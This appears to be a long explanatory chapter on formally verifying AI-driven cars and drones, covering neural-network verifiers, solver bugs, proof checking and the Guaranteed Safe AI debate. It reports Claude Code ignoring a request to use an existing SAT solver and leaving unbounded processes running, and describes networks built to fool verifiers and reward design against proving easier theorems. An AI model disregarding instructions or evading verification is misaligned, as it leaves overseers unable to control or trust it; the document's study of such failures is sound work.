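The agenda paper by Zheng and colleagues illustrates the first assumption with perception software that omits a pedestrian from the scene graph, a symbolic world model that lists objects and their relations. Suppose a car travelling at speed v must keep v²/10 + 2 metres from every listed pedestrian. If no pedestrians are listed, any speed satisfies the rule. The planner chooses 14 m/s, a solver confirms that the plan breaks no rule, and the car hits the pedestrian. Every step after the omission was logically correct. Software can also record an uncertain relation as a definite fact, or translate a correct decision into the wrong physical coordinates, and these errors are harder to notice.

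The rule for braking behind a stationary lorry illustrates the second assumption. At 30 m/s it requires a gap of 92 metres, because a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 90 metres. If a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 3) = 150 metres. It is still travelling at 18.7 m/s (67 km/h) when it reaches the lorry.

Engineers can prove the rule for every braking rate of 3 m/s² or more, but the required gap then grows to 152 metres. Covering ice that allows only 1 m/s² would add another 300 metres. Assuming a wider range of braking rates covers more roads but makes the car keep a longer gap on all of them. The model may also omit a variable. Brakes that overheat lose force during the stop, so no constant rate describes them. A proof can allow the rate to vary between 3 and 5 m/s² during the stop, but engineers still have to establish that the rate never drops below 3 m/s².

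A monitor can compare the real machine with its model during operation. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for KeYmaera X, generates such monitors from the model used in the proof. In half a second of braking on a dry road, the car should slow from 30 m/s to 27.5 m/s. If it has slowed only to 28.5 m/s, the assumption about the brakes is false. By then the lorry is 77 metres away and the car needs 135 metres to stop, so the monitor is more useful if the car tests its brakes before it needs them.

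### What engineers can prove about a neural network

The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues gives Taylor Johnson's definition of the neural network verification problem. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, the problem is to prove that the network produces an acceptable output for every input in the set.

A network is a long formula made of additions, multiplications by fixed weights and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x, between 0 and 2, measures how urgently a car must slow down, and its output y is the brake command:

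h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),  y = h₁ − h₂

A negative command would accelerate the car, so engineers want to prove that y is never negative. The crudest method passes intervals through the network. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, the method shows only that y lies between −1 and 2, which does not rule out a negative command. For y to reach −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1. No x produces both values, but the method ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x.

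Linear bound propagation preserves this connection by using straight-line functions of x as bounds. Because x is never negative, h₁ equals x. The graph of h₂ is flat up to x = 1 and then rises to 1 at x = 2, so it never goes above the line x/2. Therefore y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative.

When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries each separately. For example, one case may assume that a ReLU outputs zero, and the other that it passes its input through. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require 2³⁰⁰ cases.

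Reachability methods carry a set of possible values through the network, layer by layer. They represent the set as a geometric shape, such as a zonotope or a star set, that also records how the values depend on one another. If the output shape lies inside the acceptable set, the property holds.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and a timeout scores zero, so guessing is a bad strategy. These are some of the networks:

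| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a machine whose stability is in question | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic signs | Classifies traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| cGAN | Generates a road image and judges it | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
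| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks that people entered, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. VGGNet16 had only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

The smallest language model that Johnson proposed as a target has 135 million parameters, about as many as VGGNet16. But language models are transformers, and the competition's transformers, the ViT networks, are about 1,800 times smaller than that model. A transformer multiplies computed values together, and bounds on such products loosen quickly. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that wrote SMT programs in the previous section, has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

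A language model wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-place tool. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Language models usually propose claims for a separate tool to check, but here the model's own code does the checking, and a bug in it could let a false claim through. The competition compares rival tools' answers and runs the counterexamples they produce. These tests are good evidence that Vibecheck is usually right, but they don't prove it correct.

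The network in the proof also differs slightly from the one on the computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues tightened their competition rules this year because an allowance for rounding could make opposite answers to the same question both correct. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample against tools that claimed a proof. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

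### Why robustness to small pixel changes is not road safety

For an image classifier, the usual property is robustness. For example, a network might label a photograph "pedestrian". It is robust on this photograph if the label stays the same whenever the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. Even for a tiny colour image with 3,072 values, the claim covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, far more than anyone could test.

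However, all of those images look like the same photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left or wears a different coat, or if it is raining or dusk, many pixels change by much more than 2 levels, and the proof no longer applies. A network can also be robust but wrong. One that labels every image "empty road" passes every robustness test on photographs of empty roads, but it never detects a pedestrian.

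The property also does not account for the consequences of an error. If the car brakes for cyclists and pedestrians alike, confusing them may not matter, whereas missing a pedestrian for two seconds can be fatal. Tevfik Bultan told the seminar that he had found a similar mismatch in medical image classifiers, whose accuracy or robustness did not always align with their risk.

Engineers would like to prove that the network detects the pedestrian in every image that contains one. They can't state this formally because nobody has a formula for the set of all such images. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its five inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so a range of those inputs describes a range of real situations.

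The cGAN benchmark is an attempt to do something similar for cameras. One network generates a picture of the road, given the distance to the vehicle in front and a few numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network then evaluates the picture. Verifying the two together covers a continuous range of distances instead of small changes to one photograph. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so engineers have to check whether those pictures match what a camera records.

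### A neural controller in a closed loop

A controller's output affects its next input, so checking the network once is not enough. Closed-loop verification alternates between analyzing the network and analyzing the equations that describe the machine.

Suppose a car is 50 to 52 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 19 to 20 m/s. A verification tool calculates that the neural controller brakes at 4 to 5 m/s² for every state in this range. Half a second later, the equations of motion put the car 40.5 to 43.1 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 16.5 to 18 m/s. The tool passes this new range to the network and repeats the calculation until the car has stopped or some state in the range has reached the obstacle.

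The range of speeds has already widened from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s. Some of the combinations of distance and speed it allows are impossible, such as 43 metres at 18 m/s, because a car still going that fast would already be closer. If the network would brake too gently in an impossible state, the proof may fail even though the car is safe. Star sets reduce this problem by recording which distances go with which speeds.

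In 2019, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues used star sets to verify an emergency braking system whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning. They determined the starting conditions from which they could prove that the system stays safe. Zheng and colleagues cite the study as a precedent for guarantees about a neural controller together with a model of the machine it controls. The ARCH-COMP competition now compares tools on such problems.

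This is much closer to road safety than pixel robustness is, because the conclusion is about collisions. However, the calculation starts with numbers for distance and speed and uses fixed equations for the car. If a camera supplies the distance, someone must separately bound the error in that distance.

### The landing drone's picture of the world

Engineers can state and check such bounds in symbolic world models. Xi Zheng's NeuroStrata, an architecture for cars and drones, has symbolic mission planning at the top, a mixture of learned and symbolic reasoning in the middle, and perception and control at the bottom. The drone from the first section, NeuroSymLand, uses this design to choose a landing site.

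Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning*, print thirteen of the rules that OpenAI's o3 helped to write. Three of them are, in slightly simplified notation:

```
landable(x)  if  paved(x) or dirt(x) or grass(x)
hazard(x)    if  landable(x) and tree(y) and near_to(x, y)
safe(x)      if  landable(x) and not hazard(x)
```

The last rule makes a region safe when no hazard rule applies, so a tree that the camera network misses has no effect on the result. The first rule explains what happened when the network labelled a paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as pavement. Gravel is not on the list of landable surfaces, so the rules excluded the good site and admitted the pipes.

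The vocabulary is another limit. Its 18 named classes include "dog", "pool" and "bicycle" but not power lines, so the network can at best label a power line as a generic obstacle.

To decide whether a region is near any obstacle, the program combines the probabilities of the individual facts as if they were independent. If two obstacles are each near with probability 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This formula is sensitive to the exact number of neighbours, although Qian and colleagues write that it avoids this. If the network splits one tree into three pieces, each with probability 0.5, the result rises to 0.875 although the scene has not changed, an error that at least makes the drone more cautious.

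A formal tool could check the rules themselves. For example, a solver could search for a scene description in which the thirteen printed rules accept a region with a person in it. It would find a person on a patch of grass, because the printed rule about people inside a region covers only paved regions. The full set also contains a rule about people nearby, which probably rejects this case. Such a check covers every possible scene description, including those that experts never looked at, but it can't establish that any description is accurate.

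The results also suggest that the rules were not the main difficulty. When Qian and colleagues replaced the probabilistic rules with deterministic ones, successes fell only from 61 to 58 of 72 scenarios. They attribute most of the remaining failures to perception.

The drone chose a site even in the 11 scenarios that it got wrong. SegOpticalFlow, a baseline that judges sites by how the image moves, declined to choose in 9 scenarios and was right in 53 of the other 63. Both systems were right about 84 to 85% of the time when they chose a site. Declining may be better when a drone has enough battery to look elsewhere.

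The description also goes out of date during processing. The computer needed about a second per frame and spent more than half of that time building the scene graph. A child running at 4 m/s covers four metres in a second. The test scenarios contained few moving objects, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

### Contracts between components

The agenda paper by Zheng and colleagues recommends writing an assume–guarantee contract for each component, which states the conditions it needs and what it delivers under them. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, the contracts might look like this:

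| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight, a clean lens and a speed of at most 20 m/s | Every pedestrian within 60 metres is on the list, with a distance that is wrong by at most 3 metres |
| Controller | The two guarantees from perception and the brakes | The speed stays at or below 20 m/s, and the car stops before it reaches anyone on the list |
| Brakes | A dry road | A deceleration of at least 5 m/s² |

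A solver can check whether the contracts are compatible. Suppose the controller's designers had assumed a distance error of at most 2 metres. The solver would look for an error that the perception contract allows but the controller's assumption excludes, and it might return 2.5 metres. The designers could then make the car brake earlier or look for a better camera.

The assumptions in the table look circular, because perception relies on the controller to limit the speed and the controller relies on perception. The reasoning is sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each component keeps its guarantee at the next moment whenever the other has kept its own up to now. Under these conditions, neither component can be the first to break its guarantee.

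Contracts also reduce the work after an update. If a new camera network meets the old contract, the proof about the controller still applies. No component guarantees three of the assumptions in the table: daylight, a clean lens and a dry road. Engineers have to monitor these while the car drives, and perception should report "unknown" when any of them fails, so that an empty list of pedestrians means the camera had a clear view and perception detected nobody.

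### How to bound the error of a camera

The perception guarantee is the hardest entry in the table because nobody can derive the 3-metre figure from the network's weights. Conformal prediction estimates such a figure from data, regardless of how the network works internally.

Suppose engineers record 99 approaches to pedestrians and measure the true distances with a more accurate instrument. They note the camera's largest error on each approach and sort the 99 errors. If the 95th smallest is 3 metres, there is at least a 95% probability that the camera's largest error on the next approach will be at most 3 metres.

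If the next approach is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it doesn't exceed the 95th of the original 99.

The controller can now allow for 3 metres of error. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so with that allowance and the usual margin of 2 metres, it should brake when the camera reports 45 metres. If everything else in the contracts holds, the car stops in time on at least 95% of approaches. The proof about the controller is as strict as before, but its conclusion is now only as probable as its least certain assumption.

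A missed pedestrian counts as an infinite error in this scheme. With five or more misses among the 99 approaches, the 95th smallest error is infinite and the contract provides no guarantee. A 95% guarantee would also be far too weak for a real car. To reach one failure in a million approaches, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded approaches, and with exactly that number, none could contain a miss.

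Each number describes a whole approach, which matters because a bound that holds for 95% of individual images would fail about three times on average during an approach with 60 images.

The method assumes that the new approach and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. Recordings from sunny streets are not exchangeable with a drive in snow. A software update can also violate the assumption, because a controller that brakes later brings the camera closer to pedestrians, which changes the images it receives.

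Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. If a tenth of approaches happen at night, a camera that meets the bound on every daytime approach and half of the nighttime ones still reaches 95% overall.

A single bound can also be needlessly cautious, because a camera's error may be 3 metres at a distance of 60 metres but only half a metre at 10 metres. In 2025, Thomas Waite and colleagues proposed bounds that depend on the machine's state, which the agenda paper cites as an example of how statistical bounds can become part of a contract.

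### How far can proofs reach into the physical world?

Some researchers want to apply the same structure to far more capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches that each have three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

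Andrew Dickson objected the same year in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs concern symbols and so cannot give strong guarantees about the world. In his view, the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model and starting conditions that nobody could measure completely. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

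Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replied in 2025 that proponents accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. They argue that the model can be incomplete as long as it is conservative about whatever affects safety, and that stating its assumptions lets other people examine them.

Both sides agree that a proof can't certify its own premises, but they disagree about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful. A model of the brakes can be both. Assuming a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² covers most wet roads without anyone modelling the rubber and the water, though it requires a longer gap. For a new virus, a model loose enough to be safely true might allow so many outcomes that no action could be proved safe.

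Perception lies between the two. "The camera misses no pedestrian within 60 metres" is easy to state, and contracts show exactly where a proof would use it, but the evidence for it so far is statistical and depends on new streets resembling the recorded ones. Later results have mostly strengthened the proponents' case for systems whose equations are known. Cao and colleagues' certificates, for instance, all concern systems whose equations were given, so they do not resolve Dickson's objection.

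In their agenda paper, Zheng and colleagues take a more modest position than Dalrymple and colleagues, because they do not require general-purpose models to be verified before deployment. Where nobody can formally prove that symbols match the physical world, they rely on testing, with the Simplex architecture's safe controller as a backup. This seems right for cars and drones, which usually have a simple safe action to fall back on. It is harder to see what the safe controller would be for an AI system that designs molecules or gives advice.

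## When does the check fail, stall or give a wrong answer?

Even with a perfect specification and a cautious model of the brakes, engineers still need a checker that finishes and gives the right answer. For some kinds of questions about machines, no program can always do both. Checkers in everyday use also contain bugs, a few of which make them accept false claims.

### Questions that no program can always answer

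The drone's condition v² ≤ 2bh belongs to a class of statements that can always be decided, given enough time. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published a method that works for every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "and" and "for all". A later method by George Collins, which Z3 and cvc5 use in modified forms, can be slow because it removes the variables one at a time, and each removal can roughly square the number of polynomials. Ten polynomials can become 100 after one removal, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Most problems are far from this worst case, but Ahmed and colleagues' search for certificates already took 45 seconds on average for linear systems with ten variables.

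Once formulas may contain sines, no general method exists. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with a sine can ask whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can answer this for every equation. (A δ-complete solver escapes the problem by requiring bounded variables and tolerating small errors.)

Hybrid systems run into a similar limit even if every quantity rises or falls at a constant rate, because such a system can imitate a computer. For example, a tank can store the number n as water 1/2ⁿ metres deep. To add one, the controller drains the tank while filling an empty one at half the rate, which halves the level. To subtract one, it fills the empty tank at twice the rate. Two numbers stored this way are enough to run any computer program, though very slowly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that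 no method can tell for every program whether it will stop, so none can tell for every hybrid system whether it will reach an unsafe state.

This construction rules out a tool that works for all drones, but we can infer little from it about whether a particular drone can be verified, because at n = 50 the water would be shallower than a proton.

Simple questions can also defeat a solver through sheer numbers. Janota and Olšák (2026), in *LLM2SMT*, discuss a well-known family of formulas that contain no arithmetic at all. The first link of a chain states that x₁ equals x₂ by one of two routes, through y₁ or through z₁:

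(x₁ = y₁ and y₁ = x₂) or (x₁ = z₁ and z₁ = x₂)

The next link connects x₂ with x₃ in the same way, and so on for n links. The first x must equal the last whichever routes are true, so the correct answer to a search for a case where they differ is *unsat*. A basic SMT solver is slow to find this because it reasons only with the atomic statements in its input, and "x₁ = x₂" is not one of them. It therefore has to rule out all 2ⁿ combinations of routes one by one.

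Each link adds three variables and doubles the work. At an assumed speed of a million combinations per second, 30 links would take 18 minutes and 40 links almost 13 days. The problem becomes trivial if a preparatory step first works out that both routes imply x₁ = x₂ and adds this to the formula, so how a formula is written can matter as much as its size.

### What a missing answer means

A proposal may still be true when a solver returns *unknown* or times out. Lean proved all but one of the certificates that the solvers in LLM2Cert had left unresolved.

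Sometimes a solver gives no answer because it has a bug. *ELFuzz* (2025) reports five bugs in cvc5, two of which send it into an endless loop. One loop starts when an option command lacks a closing bracket, and the other when cvc5 simplifies certain integer expressions. A user waiting for an answer can't easily tell either loop from a hard problem.

An engineer shouldn't approve a controller after a timeout, but also shouldn't tell the language model that its proposal was wrong, because the model may then abandon a correct idea. It makes more sense to record the claim as undecided and try again after tightening the bounds on the variables, splitting the claim into cases, or switching to a different tool.

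### A rejection, a counterexample and an open goal

Suppose a language model again proposes v ≤ 2bh as the drone's invariant, omitting the square on v. How much the failed check helps the model correct the invariant depends on what the checker returns.

A bare "no" from the checker gives little information, especially when most proposals are wrong. If one proposal in a hundred is right, the verdict is nearly always "no", and by the entropy formula from the section on specifications it carries only 0.08 bits on average.

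A counterexample such as h = 1, v = 8, b = 4 shows where the proposal fails. The model still has to find the cause, and it may repair only that case, as it did when it changed 2v to 3v in the braking rule. The counterexample may also be a state that the drone never reaches, in which case it refutes the invariant even though the drone may be safe.

A theorem prover can return the part of the proof that remains open. If the user tries to prove that braking preserves v ≤ 2bh, the differential invariant rule leaves this goal:

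b − 2bv ≥ 0

This is false at any speed above half a metre per second. The term −2bv comes from the falling height, and nothing in the proposal cancels it. While the drone brakes, −v² changes at the rate +2bv, which would cancel that term, so one can infer the missing −v² almost directly from the open goal.

Some open goals are less helpful. A goal may be true but not yet proved, in which case the proposal needs no change. In a long proof, the prover may also return pages of open goals, and Kabra and colleagues' program did better when GPT-5 summarised them.

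### Training on what the checker returns

Engineers can also use a checker's answers to score a language model during reinforcement learning, so that its first proposals improve.

Training a model on yes-or-no scores often fails to improve it. In a common procedure, the model answers the same question several times, and each score is compared with the group's average. If all the answers fail, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change. For a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Even when one answer succeeds, the scores don't show where the other seven went wrong.

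Reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (RLSF), which Vijay Ganesh presented at the seminar, gives more detailed scores by using the error report from a solver, compiler or algebra program to score each token separately (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024). One task was to translate line-by-line English descriptions into C++ programs. If one line of a program has an error, the tokens in that line score 0 and all the others score 1. If the program compiles, every token scores between 1 and 2, depending on how many tests the program passes.

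They first trained three small models on example translations and then continued with one of two kinds of reward. The table gives the average share of tests that the resulting programs passed:

| Language model | Examples only | With yes-or-no reward | With token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B | 9.9% | 24.7% | 41.3% |
| Stable Code 3B | 10.8% | 10.9% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.9% | 8.1% | 25.9% |

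The yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token-level reward also depended on test results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from including the tests rather than from showing the model where its errors were. A fairer comparison would have given the yes-or-no reward only to programs that passed their tests.

The same study also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to get 24. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, solved one game in 100 before training, one after training with yes-or-no rewards, and 26 after training with token-level rewards. GPT-4 solved 69 with no such training. The trained models are old and small, and the study's puzzles, programs and three chemistry tasks don't involve a controller. The experiments don't include counterexamples, so they can't show whether a counterexample teaches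 a model more than the location of an error does.

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, applied the idea to a model with 119 billion parameters that translates mathematical proofs into Lean. Their reward rises in steps:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No file, a crash or a timeout | 0 |
| A file that Lean rejects | 0.05 |
| An unfinished proof of the wrong theorem | 0.15 |
| A complete proof of the wrong theorem | 0.30 |
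| An unfinished proof of the right theorem | 0.50 |
| A complete proof of the right theorem | 0.90 to 1 |

Failed attempts in the same group can now receive different scores, so the model can learn from them. The order also discourages the model from proving something easier than the theorem it was given.

The reward treats missing answers as failures, and a timeout scores lower than a file with a typing error. To decide whether a theorem is the right one, a program tries to prove it equivalent to a reference version. If its automatic tactics can prove neither direction, the theorem counts as wrong, even though it may be equivalent.

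The trained system produced complete proofs of correctly stated theorems for 36.7% of 771 test problems within four attempts. Before training, the same model reached 22.6% with an automatically improved set of tools and instructions. Jana and colleagues changed those tools further during training and taught the model to match informal and formal texts, so the 14-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

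### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

Researchers look for bugs in solvers by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4 read the documentation of Z3 and cvc5 and write programs that generate pieces of formulas. They inserted these pieces into old formulas that had once triggered bugs, and ran both solvers on the results. If one solver returned *sat* and the other *unsat*, they put the values from the *sat* answer into the formula to see which solver was wrong.

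About ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, and the solvers' developers confirmed 43 of them. This is how the 45 break down:

| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| The solver crashes | 20 | 15 |
| *Sat* is right, but the values don't satisfy the formula | 4 | 2 |
| The solver returns *sat* for *unsat* or the reverse | 3 | 1 |

A false *unsat* is the dangerous error for safety because it makes the check accept a false safety claim and comes with no values to test. A false *sat* makes the check reject a good proposal, but substituting the returned values into the formula exposes the mistake.

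Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, found an example of a false *sat* that a reader can check by hand. The formula contained a cosine, but it simplified to the question of whether two whole numbers a and b satisfy

12 = b · (a / 0.57936)

The product of a and b would have to be 6.95232, which is impossible for whole numbers, but Z3 returned *sat* with invalid values. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug. Over six months, the same campaign uncovered 18 confirmed new bugs in Z3 and 19 in cvc5, counting bugs of every kind.

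These numbers don't give the probability that a solver is wrong about a braking rule. Fuzzers deliberately build strange formulas, and most of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found were only in unreleased development versions of the solvers. But three of the Z3 bugs had survived for more than six years, and fuzzing can't show how many remain.

Other formal tools have similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that verification tools are critical software, and recounts how fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, which analyses C programs. Fuzzing also found soundness bugs in commercial programs that chip makers use to confirm that a circuit matches its C description before they approve the design. Researchers have also fuzzed the compiler of Dafny, a language whose programs come with proofs. If such a compiler silently mistranslates a proved program, the proof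 is still correct but doesn't cover the code that runs.

### Wrong answers about neural networks

Testing a verifier for neural networks is harder, because nobody may know the right answer for a difficult network. *SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by training networks to be wrong at chosen inputs and right nearly everywhere else, so that ordinary searches for errors would miss those inputs. A verifier that reports such a network as correct must be mistaken. The benchmark's 206 planted counterexamples revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

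The team behind α,β-CROWN then entered the benchmark in the annual competition for these tools. Every problem in the benchmark's 2025 edition had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any *unsat* answer as a likely bug. Ladner and colleagues kept the benchmark for 2026 and added a second type of network.

The rounding mentioned in the previous section can also undermine a correct proof about a network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a tiny example in the standard double-precision format, which keeps 53 binary digits:

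(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0,  but  (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits, one more than double-precision arithmetic keeps, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. If a network computed its brake command as (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, a proof that assumed exact arithmetic would guarantee a command of 1, but the car would receive 0. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time, which can change the rounding, so the same network can give different outputs on the same input.

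Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested. An engineer is unlikely to build one by accident, so the risk is mainly in networks from untrusted suppliers. Making the verifier's own calculations more precise wouldn't help, because it would still be analysing a network that differs from the one in the car. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned about rounding, and it suggests either modelling the car's actual arithmetic or using networks with whole-number weights and values, which avoid the problem.

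### Proofs that another program can check

The best protection against a false *unsat* is to make the solver write out a proof. For the drone's clearance check in the first section, the input lines were "not p" and "p or q", where p stands for a ≥ 3 and q for a ≥ 5. The proof has three steps:

1. "p or not q", because a number that is at least 5 is also at least 3.
2. "p", from "p or q" and step 1, because p follows whether q is true or false.
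3. A contradiction, from step 2 and "not p".

A checker only has to confirm these steps, so it can be much smaller than the solver.

cvc5 can write its proofs in several formats. One of them, Alethe, has its own checker, called Carcara, and Isabelle can also replay proofs in that format. With two others, LFSC and the newer CPC, a separate file defines the permitted rules and a small general-purpose checker applies them. Writing proofs slows the solver down, and long searches produce enormous files. Nonlinear arithmetic, which controllers need most, is also among the hardest areas to cover, and where a solver can't justify a step in detail, its proof may contain a gap. Anyone who accepts a machine-written proof should therefore screen it for unproved assumptions.

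Another option, which takes longer, is to translate the proof into a theorem prover such as Lean and have its kernel recheck every step.

If no proof is available, engineers can run a second solver. This would have caught the errors that Sun and colleagues found by comparing solvers. Agreement between two solvers on *unsat* is good evidence, but a checked proof is better because two solvers can share a mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately from the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

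### A solver that a language model wrote

Janota and Olšák's main experiment shows what each kind of check adds when there is no reason to trust the solver. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, write a complete SMT solver with no human-written code. The solver handles only equality with uninterpreted functions, the theory that treats "about to cross" as an undefined symbol.

The first version didn't handle "and", "or" and "not" at all. Claude also wrote its own simple SAT solver, although the researchers had asked it to use an existing one. It ran this solver without a time limit, so forgotten processes kept running in the background.

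A later bug was of the dangerous kind, because in a safety check it would have approved a false claim. The solver represents "true" and "false" as two objects, and in some formulas it allowed an expression to equal both at once. This made "true" equal to "false", so the solver returned *unsat* because of a contradiction in its own bookkeeping, not in the formula.

To find such bugs, the researchers had Claude write a generator of random formulas and a script that compared the new solver's answers with those of an established one. Claude could usually fix a bug once it had a formula that produced a wrong answer. The finished solver did well on a standard collection of problems, with three minutes for each:

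| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Z3 | 7,500 |
| cvc5 | 7,494 |
| Claude's solver | 7,468 |
| Claude's solver without preparatory simplification | 7,355 |

Comparison with an established solver only works on formulas that the established solver can answer. For *sat* answers, Claude's solver can instead print its values, and another solver confirms that they satisfy the formula. For *unsat* answers, the researchers asked Claude to make its solver write a Lean proof. This was probably the hardest part of the project, and they eventually had to write an example proof themselves for Claude to copy.

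Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 proofs, about 7%. In 2,244 cases one of Lean's automatic tactics failed, and most of the other failures were timeouts. None of the proofs turned out to be wrong, but 3,884 answers remain unconfirmed, and for those the user has to rely on the random tests and on agreement with older solvers. A user can trust the 285 confirmed answers even though a language model wrote the solver, provided that the problem in the Lean file matches the original.

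The 7% could be improved, since Janota and Olšák note that better methods for SMT proofs exist and that Lean isn't particularly suited to this task. Even so, the language model produced a competitive solver much more easily than checkable proofs of the solver's answers. Seminar participants had warned against confusing the two, and the report by Zheng and colleagues states that help from a language model "must not be conflated with formal soundness".

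### How good is the evidence?

Bugs in checkers are rare enough that they probably explain few of the successes in the earlier sections. The small size of many experiments is a larger weakness. Kabra and colleagues proved five theorems. Janota and Olšák describe one solver from one development process, and a single case can't show how often a second attempt would succeed.

Results also depend on how many attempts the researchers allow. AutoReal-Prover's success rate rose from 37% with five attempts to 52% with 256. If a paper reports results for only one number of attempts, readers can't tell how much the success rate would change with more or fewer.

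Some of the test answers may have been in the training data. The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so the model behind AutoReal-Prover may have been trained on some of them before its developers set their test theorems aside. Many of the systems in the certificate benchmarks come from published papers. This doesn't weaken the individual proofs, but it makes success on an unpublished controller harder to predict. Jana and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on theorems with no public Lean version, although most have public proofs in another formal language, Mizar. Their scores also depend on two language models used to judge whether each theorem had the right meaning.

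The most important missing comparison is with experts who work without a language model. Neither the anecdote about the coolant theorem nor He and colleagues' estimate of the effort saved can replace it. A proper trial would give new controllers to engineers of similar experience, let half of them use a language model, and count all their hours, including time spent checking formulas and on failed attempts. The cost of a few dollars per proof in Kabra and colleagues' study covers only the calls to GPT-5, not the work of the people who wrote the five theorems.
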